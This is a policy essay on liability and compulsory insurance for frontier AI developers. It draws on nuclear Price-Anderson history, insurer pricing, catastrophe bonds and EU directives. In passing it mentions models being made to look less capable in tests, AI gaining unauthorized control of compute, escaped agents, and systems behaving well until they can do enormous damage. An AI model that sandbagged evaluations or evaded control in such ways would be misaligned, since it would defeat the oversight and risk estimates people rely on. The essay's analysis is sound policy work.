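By these standards, frontier developers look hard to stop. DuPont's $40 million would be about four hours of Anthropic's sales at the October rate. If expected liability cost a quarter of the price, as in the aircraft estimate, Anthropic's share would be about $20 billion a year. A quarter of sales is more than its adjusted operating margin of 19 percent, so the company would have to raise prices or spend less. But even if Anthropic could pay for all the damage, its expected cost would be that high only if it had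 a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. If it could lose at most $100 billion, the chance would have to be 20 percent.

The AI industry's main suppliers are also unlikely to leave. Implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, whereas AI is Nvidia's main business and the main reason for the cloud companies' record spending. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. If courts made cloud providers liable for their customers' models, the providers would probably demand guarantees and higher prices before giving up the business.

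Insurers and investors have less reason to stay, because they can put their money elsewhere. OpenAI is more exposed to their leaving than Anthropic is, since OpenAI is unprofitable and its revenue has stopped growing. A large lawsuit with an uncertain outcome could make its next funding round harder to raise long before any verdict. Google can pay for its AI research with profits from its other businesses, but it has far more to lose in court, as DuPont did.

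Frontier developers also resemble DuPont in selling a general-purpose input to thousands of smaller companies, many of which would go bankrupt after a serious accident. If a startup builds a medical assistant on a frontier model, harms its patients and fails, the patients will sue the developer, which may have earned very little from the startup. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might respond by refusing to serve the riskiest customers. Medical startups would then lose access to the best models, but the developer would continue its own research at the same pace, as DuPont did with its polymers.

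A developer can avoid that kind of liability by dropping a few customers. Liability for training or possessing a dangerous model, as in the Future of Life Institute's bill, is much harder to avoid, because the developer would have to give up the model.

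## The Price-Anderson Act and nuclear power

An electric utility that built a nuclear reactor in the 1950s took on this kind of liability, because the danger came from owning the reactor. A bad accident could cost far more than the utility was worth, and private insurers would cover only $60 million of it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor owners carry insurance and limits how much they can owe for an accident. Some researchers now propose similar rules for frontier AI.

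### Why private companies held back

The federal government controlled all nuclear technology until 1954, when Congress opened it to private companies. Contractors on the wartime atomic bomb project had worked under a government promise to cover their liability, but a utility with its own reactor had none. A contractors' group told the Department of Energy (2021) that uncertainty about liability slowed private companies' entry and might have driven them out. LexPlug's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc*, a summary of a later court case, recounts that industry representatives consistently told Congress they would have to withdraw unless their liability was limited.

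They had an obvious interest in making this threat, but it was believable because General Electric and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, had large turbine and household appliance businesses to protect. DuPont was in a similar position when it later stopped supplying implant makers.

Under the 1957 act, the owner of a large reactor had to buy $60 million of insurance, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million more. The act capped everyone's combined liability to victims at the total, $560 million. Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years, according to ELR's *Accidents and Bookies* (2011).

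### How the act works now

The owner of each plant site must now buy $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers offer. It comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses American reactors.)

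If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, every reactor owner in the country has to help pay for the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors in this pool, so the available money is

$500 million + 95 × $158 million = $15.5 billion

A 5 percent surcharge on reactor owners can raise the total to $16.3 billion, which is the cap on the industry's liability for one accident. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so victims might wait more than six years for the full amount. If the damage exceeds the cap, Congress decides whether to pay more, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. In Europe, the Paris Convention on nuclear liability provides at least €1.5 billion from private, national and international funds, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded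 Law* (2026).

The owners' pool gradually replaced the government's promise. Congress created the pool in 1975, at $5 million per reactor. In 1978, a $560 million accident would have cost reactor owners $315 million, insurers $140 million and the government $105 million, according to the Supreme Court opinion reproduced by Leagle. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in 1982, the pool and the insurance could cover the whole $560 million, and the government's promise effectively ended for large reactors.

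The act also channels claims to the reactor's owner. If a supplier's faulty valve causes an accident, the owner's insurance and the pool pay for the damage. Since 1966, the owner has also had to give up most of its legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. The result is close to strict liability, up to the cap, though victims still have to prove that the radiation harmed them. A federal judge struck the act down in 1977, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1978 in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.*

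Small reactors get easier terms. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one reactor, so its owner would owe the pool at most $166 million instead of almost $1 billion. A reactor below 100 megawatts does not have to join the pool.

Congress originally meant the act to last ten years. In March 2024, it used a large spending law to extend the act to new reactors licensed up to the end of 2065, which will bring the act's life to 108 years. The anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear complains in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* (2024) that there were no hearings.

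### What Three Mile Island cost

The worst American nuclear accident was the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action over economic losses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the NRC (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), puts the total at about $71 million, including $29 million for expenses such as legal costs. The site's own insurance covered all of it, and no American accident has ever drawn on the owners' pool.

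Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost $973 million, almost fourteen times as much as the liability claims. A reactor owner therefore has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown even if it isn't liable for harm to its neighbors.

A worse accident could easily exceed the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The $16.3 billion limit would cover 18 percent of that. But Fukushima involved three reactors, and the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, a little over half the damage.

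### What the cap is worth to a reactor owner

The liability cap is a subsidy if it saves owners the cost of insuring against larger accidents. The subsidy is worth the difference between the premium for full coverage and the premium for coverage up to the cap. Nobody sells full coverage, so economists have to estimate what it would cost.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy as the expected damage above the liability cap. They calculated this from a curve that gives the chance of an accident of each size, which they fitted to the premium for the first $160 million of coverage and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident.

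Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, found a mistake in how the two economists had read the insurance contract. The insurer pays the first $160 million of damage from any accident, including much larger ones. The correct equation for one reactor is therefore

(expected yearly damage from accidents below $160 million) + ($160 million × yearly chance of a larger accident) = $280,000

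where $280,000 is the part of the premium that covers expected losses. Dubin and Rothwell had left out the second term. With it included, the same premium has to cover more accidents, so accidents must be rarer and the subsidy smaller.

| Estimate of the subsidy per reactor-year | With the $560 million cap | With a cap of $7 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $22 million |
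| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Energy Information Administration, 1992 | | about $28 million |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | | $0.6 million |

The third row divides an industry total of $3.05 billion, reported by the campaign group NIRS, among about 110 reactors. The last row comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, which used engineering studies of two power plants instead of insurance premiums. Its figures are not quite consistent. It describes an accident that would do $500 billion of damage and happen three times in 100 million years, which works out to an average of $15,000 a year, not $600,000.

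The estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how bad the worst accident would be. Heyes and Liston-Heyes also applied their method to a Canadian reactor, and the estimated subsidy became at least 150 times as large when they raised the worst-case damage from $1 billion to $100 billion. Anthony Heyes later rejected the American estimates, including the one he had helped to produce. In the magazine Regulation (2002), he pointed out that the method assumes somebody at the insurance company knows the true risk, and "no such person exists". He guessed that the subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a reactor that generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, that is $40 million to $2.4 billion a year, and all but one of the estimates in the table are below that range.

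Geoffrey Rothwell later argued that the act gives the industry no direct subsidy, according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. He reasoned that without the act, a company would buy whatever insurance it could get and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded its coverage, so victims would receive less. He is right that unlimited liability would not have made a utility pay for a $100 billion accident, but the cap still protects the utility's own assets, which its owners care about.

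### Whether the cap sped up nuclear power

The Congressional Research Service considers the liability limits crucial to establishing the industry in the 1950s, and Beyond Nuclear says the industry would never have built its first reactor without them. Heyes and Liston-Heyes quote a utility executive who called Canada's cap a prerequisite for building the Point Lepreau plant there. Much of this evidence comes from people who wanted a cap or wanted to abolish one, but the agreement between the two sides makes it more credible.

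Liability could have stopped the nuclear industry even at an expected cost of a few million dollars a year or less, because in 1957 nobody had enough experience to calculate that cost, and a board of directors may refuse a small chance of losing the whole company. Lenders can still react this way. In July 2026, Japan's part in a $40 billion project to build reactors in Tennessee and Alabama stalled because its lenders feared liability for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a repost of a Financial Times story. American officials had assured the lenders, but not in writing, that they would owe nothing.

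Even with the liability cap, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978. By late 2008, new federal incentives and rising natural gas prices had encouraged companies to announce up to 30. Gas prices then fell, and most of the projects went on hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). Two reactors in Georgia started operating in 2023 and 2024 after long delays and large cost overruns. A utility in South Carolina abandoned two of the same design in 2017. Seven of the thirteen reactors that closed between 2013 and 2022 could not compete in their electricity markets.

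The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimates show that liability had little effect on the cost of nuclear power by then. The office expected electricity from a new nuclear plant to cost about 30 percent more than electricity from coal or gas, mainly because the plant cost so much to build. Extra design and licensing work could add up to 15 percent for the first plant of a new type. Removing the liability cap would probably have added no more than 1 percent. Licensing and construction costs are hard to separate, because when a regulator demands a design change, construction also takes longer and the owner pays interest in the meantime.

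The government now offers the nuclear industry loans as well as a liability cap. In June 2026 it conditionally committed $17.5 billion in loans to buy major components for up to ten reactors, according to nuclear-news' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026).

### Whether insurance made reactors safer

Supporters of the nuclear model say it made plants safer. Reddy, in an essay on insurance and frontier AI, argues that the owners' pool gave every operator a stake in the others' safety, and that American Nuclear Insurers sent engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements. The industry also has its own inspectors at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to belong to INPO. When one utility did not act on INPO's warnings, INPO shared them with the company's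 board and the NRC, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

The pool probably deserves only part of the credit. The industry didn't found INPO until after the accident at Three Mile Island, when the pool had already existed for four years. The expected payments are also modest. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of an accident that damages a reactor core at 5 percent over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. Even if every such accident used up the whole pool, each reactor's expected payment would be $790,000 a year. Operators had more to fear from new regulations and a hostile public after another accident.

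The mutual insurer mainly covers damage to the plants themselves, and the NRC requires that coverage under a separate rule. A government could therefore make companies buy insurance and accept inspections without capping their liability. An insurer needs a limit on its policy, but the policyholder can still owe any damages above that limit, as drivers do after a very expensive car accident.

The cap also weakens the incentive for safety. Once the damage exceeds the cap, preventing further damage doesn't reduce the owner's liability. Heyes found almost no hard evidence on how much this affects operators' behavior, and NRC rules limit how much they can skimp on safety. The benefit of NRC inspections may well outweigh the harm from the cap, but nobody has measured either.

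### Trout's nuclear model for AI

Kierans and colleagues call nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) draws on the nuclear parallel to propose making developers of frontier models liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers could define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or the target, such as critical infrastructure.

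Liability would be strict and exclusive. Exclusive liability means that victims could collect only from the developer, not from other companies such as cloud providers. Insurers could then offer the developer more coverage, because they would not have to set aside money for the same accident under several companies' policies. The law would cap the developer's total liability and require insurance up to that cap. The government would cover risks that no insurer could take on.

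Compulsory insurance is meant partly to address the judgment-proof problem. Trout also thinks the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. Without an insurance requirement, they would ignore the possibility of a distant lawsuit. A premium would make them pay now, based on someone else's estimate of the risk.

Copying the nuclear pool would be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. If five developers each contributed $158 million, they would raise $790 million. To cover $200 billion, each would have to pledge $40 billion, about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in a year.

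Reddy points out other differences. Nuclear insurers could study fairly stable designs and trace an accident to a particular reactor, while AI models change quickly and may be only one of several causes of a disaster. A meltdown also destroys the owner's reactor, whereas a developer whose AI model helps someone attack a power grid still has its chips and model. The developer therefore has less self-interest in preventing a disaster than a reactor owner does.

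### Whether a cap would speed up AI

A liability cap would raise costs for some developers, although it might seem to make dangerous technology cheaper to build. Trout wants a cap well above what the developer could pay by itself. Under ordinary strict liability, a developer with $100 billion of assets and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of only $100 million a year, because it can't lose more than its assets. With a $200 billion cap and insurance for the full amount, the cost is $200 million a year, plus the insurer's expenses. If the developer spends as much on compute as Anthropic, the resulting delay grows from 7 hours to 14.

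The cap would help richer companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, is worth more than $1 trillion, so uncapped strict liability for the same risk could cost it an expected $1 billion a year. The $200 billion cap would reduce this to $200 million.

Trout defends a limit on liability partly by arguing that a cap much higher than $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would only reduce how much AI they develop. Someone who wants to slow frontier AI would see that reduction as a reason for a higher cap. Strict liability also reduces activity in Shavell's taxi example. Trout would accept a smaller reduction in activity to keep premiums affordable, because frontier AI may have large benefits for other people.

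Heyes would object to supporting an industry in this way. He argues that if a government wants more nuclear power, it should give the industry cash and leave the incentives for safety intact. The same argument would apply to AI. The history of the Price-Anderson Act also suggests that a temporary cap for a young industry can become permanent.

A liability cap would probably speed up AI less than it sped up nuclear power. In 1957, companies said they would not build reactors without a cap, whereas AI companies are already building at record speed without a general liability shield. Fear of liability stops few of them, so a cap would change little, and compulsory insurance would add a cost. A cap would matter more if lawmakers had first imposed heavy liability, as in the Future of Life Institute's bill, because it would then remove a cost that might have slowed developers.

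## Compulsory insurance for frontier developers

The Price-Anderson Act pairs compulsory insurance with a cap on liability, but a government could require the insurance without the cap. A frontier developer would need a minimum amount of coverage before it could train or release a model. It would pay a premium every year, even if a catastrophe were decades away. Because the insurer would be risking its own money, it could ask the developer to make changes before agreeing to cover it. If no insurer was willing, the developer could not train or release the model.

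Where insurance is compulsory, withdrawing it can stop an industry. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from the think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), gives the example of Iranian oil. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off tankers carrying the oil from liability insurance. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so most of the world's tankers stopped taking Iranian oil and Iran's exports fell sharply.

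### What a premium would cost

Suppose a law requires $2 billion of cover, and the insurer sees a 1 percent chance each year of having to pay all of it. The premium has to cover three costs:

- The expected loss is 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million.
- The insurer has to keep $2 billion available in safe assets. If its investors want 8 percentage points more than those assets earn, that costs $160 million a year.
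- Inspections, model tests and administration cost another $20 million.

The total is $200 million, or 10 percent of the cover. These inputs are invented, but the result is close to what insurers have said they might charge. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports from conversations with insurers that up to a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes might cost 6 to 10 percent of the cover. Ordinary cyber insurance usually costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent.

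The table applies the 10 percent rate to Anthropic. It treats the premium as a surcharge on compute spending of almost $40 billion a year, and assumes an elasticity of 1 and effective compute that grows 24-fold a year.

| Required cover | Yearly premium | Share of Anthropic's annualized revenue | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $30 million | 0.04% | 2 hours |
| $2 billion | $200 million | 0.25% | 14 hours |
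| $20 billion | $2 billion | 2.5% | 6 days |

Most of the premium pays for idle capital, so the premium depends much more on the amount of cover than on the developer's safety. A developer that halves its risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent saves only $10 million of its $200 million premium. An insurer with many unrelated risks can use the same capital to back several of them, which lowers the premium and makes it more sensitive to safety.

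For very large policies, the cost of capital could make insurance slow developers much more than liability alone. Trout's nuclear model caps liability at $200 billion. If the yearly risk of a loss that size is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If the insurer had to hold the whole $200 billion, the capital would cost another $16 billion a year, and the delay would grow from 14 hours to 39 days. But nobody sells a policy that large. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of cover in total, and expects insurers to start refusing AI catastrophe cover somewhere above $500 million.

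### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Most business insurance policies today neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, by Rosanes, describes a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which found that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such conventional policies. Trout expects this cover to pay for most of the small accidents seen so far. Catastrophes are less likely to be covered, because existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

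Insurers are now preparing to remove "silent" cover, which is cover for AI losses under policies that don't mention AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released exclusions for generative AI that took effect on January 1, 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, mostly the standard ones, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of the requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, drafted its own exclusion for any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover just because a plaintiff alleges that it used AI. Insurers may choose not to use approved exclusions, and AIG says it has no current plans to use them. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, which can leave a loss that no policy covers.

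Frontier developers have little insurance. By October 2025, OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, equal to about two days of its current sales. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle a single copyright case, and is paying from its own funds.

Specialist insurers mainly serve the businesses that use AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC's founders include Anthropic's first product hire and a former chief operating officer of METR, according to Fortune (2025). Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial".

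CSIS argues that the exclusions will slow AI adoption, because many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as forbidden. Developers' contracts make this worse. OpenAI, for example, caps its liability to a business customer at twelve months of fees, except in some copyright cases, and the customer bears any further loss. CSIS wants more insurance to speed up adoption. The research received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors for AI, which is one of the report's main recommendations.

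So far there is little sign of a slowdown. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months after the standard exclusions took effect, but many customers may still have had older policies. CSIS doesn't expect the exclusions to become normal until the next round of renewals. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such fears will prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market is forming. Even if CSIS is right, the exclusions would slow frontier developers only by reducing their sales, much as a token tax would, because they don't stop anyone from training a model.

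### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else pays for part of their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout's 2025 article asks when insurers do enough to outweigh it. (Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but did the research before joining.)

The first condition is that companies were already taking too little care. If customers already punish a company for unsafe products, an insurer has little to correct. Studies of pollution insurance fit this idea. Insurance sometimes increased pollution from small, frequent spills, but it seems to have reduced the harm from severe accidents such as leaks from underground storage tanks.

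Insurers must also have the means and a reason to reduce risk. Trout finds that they work hardest at this when they have a few large customers, since inspecting one company with a $1 billion policy costs less than inspecting a thousand companies with $1 million policies. Specialized insurers reduce risk better than general ones, and mutual insurers, which their customers own, have the best record. A single insurer may also invest more in safety than competing insurers would, because no competitor can take its customers after it has paid to make them safer.

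The type of liability also affects how insurers reduce claims, which they can do by preventing accidents or by making lawsuits harder to win. After cyberattacks, some insurers provided lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because the findings could serve as evidence of negligence. Insurers gain less from hiding carelessness under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence. After American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and engineers into factories. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, although better technology and other safety laws could explain some of the decline.

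Insurers price risk badly when harm appears decades later, as it did with asbestos, or when they have not thought of the danger. Before September 11, 2001, they covered terrorism without pricing it, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They did better with nuclear power, which they knew was dangerous. In the 1970s, their estimate of one serious accident in 400 reactor-years was much closer to the actual rate than the government's estimate of one in 20,000.

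Trout concludes that insurance could considerably reduce the risks from frontier AI, but only the risks of catastrophe, and only if the law requires the right kind of policy. Developers are racing for customers, and each pays for safety research that also helps its competitors.

The article contrasts two laws. A broad one would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of insurance against all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete to sell it, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait for claims before learning much about the risk. Trout prefers a narrow law that would require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, at least $2 billion each, against named catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude those catastrophes, and with that much money at stake they would have a strong reason to study a developer before anything went wrong.

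Insurance of this size would do little to solve the judgment-proof problem. If a developer with $100 billion of assets buys $20 billion of cover, victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe can collect $120 billion instead of $100 billion. Trout expects the main benefit to come from the insurer's supervision.

Insurance could slow developers even if insurers can't tell a safe company from a dangerous one. They can still charge more to companies that are larger or deploy their models more widely. Trout sees this as a way to slow the race between developers, but calls a complete halt caused by a lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory".

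### Insurers instead of auditors

Under several recent bills, government-licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organizations, would check frontier developers. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would usually choose and pay these auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks took their securities to whichever rating agency was most generous, and Weil expects developers to choose auditors the same way. He would have insurers do the checking instead, because they lose money if they approve a dangerous developer.

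Supporters of private auditors often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified electrical products since the 1890s. Weil answers that fire insurers backed it in its early decades because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but their customers want safe products for themselves. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought it, so customers have less reason to insist on safety.

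CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas AI auditors would need a public license. It adds that some bills ban auditors' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. An insurer could also use an auditor's report while risking its own money. Weil accepts that insurers could hire outside evaluators, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the auditor should answer to the developer or the insurer.

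Under Weil's plan, a policy covers the whole company for a year. The insurer would reassess the risk after a new frontier training run was proposed, a model's weights were to be released or an unexpected new ability appeared. These reassessments could delay a developer more than the premium would. For example, a two-week wait for approval before a training run would be much longer than the 14-hour delay from the premium on a $2 billion policy, though the developer could avoid much of the wait by applying early. Weil says it would be "the system working" if a company had to slow down because it couldn't afford the premium.

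In earlier work, Weil proposed that the required insurance cover rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A government might, for instance, require $500 million for most frontier models and $20 billion for one that could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers could not avoid the higher requirement by using less compute, as they can with a compute threshold. But nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the higher requirement might apply only after the dangerous model exists. Developers would also have a reason to make their models look less capable in tests.

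### Catastrophe bonds, mutuals and government backstops

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers won't. Reti and Weil's essay *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a yearly fee, called a coupon. If a defined AI disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money.

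Investors in such bonds want much more than their expected loss. The essay assumes that they expect to lose 2 percent of the fund a year and want an extra return of four to six times that:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the fund

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. Anthropic takes in $10 million in roughly an hour, so the payment would not noticeably slow it. According to the essay, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even if total premiums were 14 percent of $5 billion, each of the five developers would pay $140 million a year.

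The bond also has to specify what counts as a disaster. Tying payment to court awards is accurate but can delay it for years. Tying it to a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized control of a certain amount of computing, allows faster payment, but the amount may not match the harm. Payment could instead depend on the whole industry's losses, which avoids arguments about whose model was responsible but weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. To restore some of that incentive, the essay proposes a surcharge on the coupon based on an independent safety rating.

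Investors may be wary of the bonds because a major AI disaster would probably also push down AI stocks, so they would lose money on both at once. The essay suggests they could offset this by betting against technology stocks. It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the public would learn that the risk may be higher than developers had assumed. If the law required the bonds, a failed sale would also stop the developer.

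*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would use the developers' own money and expertise to enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. If developers refuse to cooperate, Trout sees the alternative as a joint underwriting association, in which the government makes ordinary insurers offer cover together. A mutual would charge less because it returns any surplus to its members. This makes it the better choice for affordable safety supervision, but the association would slow frontier development more.

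A mutual run by a few competitors would also raise antitrust problems. American law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but still forbids boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to insure a developer that its members wanted to stop.

Government backstops cover losses that private insurers can't. After insurers stopped covering terrorism in 2001, construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without terrorism cover. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act the next year. The Act requires insurers to offer the cover and pay the first part of a large loss. The government pays most of the rest, and the Treasury can recover money through later surcharges on premiums. Total payouts are limited to $100 billion a year.

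CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar program for AI, but with more private money paying out before the government's. It cites a sketch by AIUC and other organizations in which about $500 million of private cover would pay first, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and then federal money. Such a backstop would make an insurance requirement less effective at slowing developers, because they could get insurance that private companies had refused to sell. The government could charge them for the risk it takes on, which Trout compares to a Pigouvian tax, but it would then have to estimate that risk itself.

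### Pricing losses that have never happened

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. Weil points out that they insured the first satellites without a record of losses, and that they can charge more when they are unsure of the risk. An insurer can also test an AI model by trying to make it misbehave, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor. But a test score helps set premiums only if it predicts how often losses happen and how large they are. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, there is no known public demonstration of that link.

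Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest borrowing an exercise from the terrorism program. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and makes insurers estimate their losses from it. The 2026 scenario combined a plane crash into data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. A version for AI would give insurers better estimates of the damage, though not of how likely it is.

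Losses that happen together are harder to insure than losses that are merely unfamiliar. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million to an AI error. The expected total is $100 million. If the errors are independent, the total will almost never exceed $130 million, so the insurer needs little extra capital. If all the businesses use the same model and would fail together, the insurer has a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer needs $10 billion to be sure of paying every claim. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage caused losses of this kind when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world.

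Private cover is also far too small for the worst cases. Even $20 billion is only about an eight-hundredth of the coronavirus pandemic's estimated cost to the United States. An insurer pays nothing for damage above its policy limit, so it has no more at stake in preventing that damage than a paid auditor does. Weil accepts this and relies partly on stronger security, containment and monitoring, which reduce both moderate and extreme risks. These measures help with a stolen model or an escaped agent, but less with a system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage.

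### Lenient insurers and self-insurance

Weil's argument against auditors who compete for customers could also apply to insurers. An insurer that charges too little for car insurance finds out within a year or two. But if it covers a frontier developer with a 1 percent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, it has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim for one. Its managers could collect premiums and bonuses during those years and leave the loss to their successors.

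Cyber insurance gives some reason for concern. Law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while enforcing few security requirements. Trout replies that insurers have recently begun to scan their customers' systems continuously and to require measures such as multi-factor authentication. For AI, Trout would accept only insurers with strong financial ratings and expects a single specialized insurer to take the whole market. Developers could then no longer shop around for a lenient insurer, though a mutual might still be lenient toward the developers that own it.

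The largest developers could avoid outside insurers by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google, Microsoft and Meta already use captives for some risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. If the law made a captive hold $2 billion in safe assets, the developer would still bear the cost of tying up that money, but nobody outside the company could refuse to cover a training run. Trout would therefore not let developers use captives to meet the requirement. Otherwise Google could insure itself while smaller competitors paid high premiums or went without cover.

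### No law requires it yet

No jurisdiction appears to have made frontier developers insure against catastrophic harm. The CSIS report, which covers the United States, the European Union, Britain and China, describes no such law. Illinois and New York require frontier developers to undergo outside audits but not to carry insurance. In March 2026, China issued guidelines to expand insurance for AI and other priority technologies in order to speed up their adoption.

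The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance modeled on the nuclear power industry's. Weil thinks Congress could require such insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 that would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors.

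## AI liability bills from 2022 to 2026

The European Union came closer than the United States to making AI companies buy insurance. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance, with compensation capped at €2 million for deaths and injuries from one incident. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, left both ideas out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022. It promised only to reconsider them about five years after the law took effect.

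### Two European directives

Under the 2022 proposal, victims would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault, but doing so would have been easier. If a faulty AI screening tool rejected a job applicant, for example, a court could have ordered the developer to hand over its records about the tool. If the applicant then proved that the developer had broken a relevant rule and that the breach had plausibly affected the decision, the court would have presumed that it had, unless the developer proved otherwise.

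Industry groups and some governments thought the EU's AI Act and product liability rules already did enough. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering it through Parliament, protested that only big technology companies would benefit.

The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that made manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI, which the old one did not clearly treat as a product. It exempts only free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. A developer can also owe damages for a defect that arises after the sale,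 for example through an update.

The revised directive helps victims prove their claims in many of the same ways as the withdrawn one. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the company refuses or if it broke a mandatory safety rule. When the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

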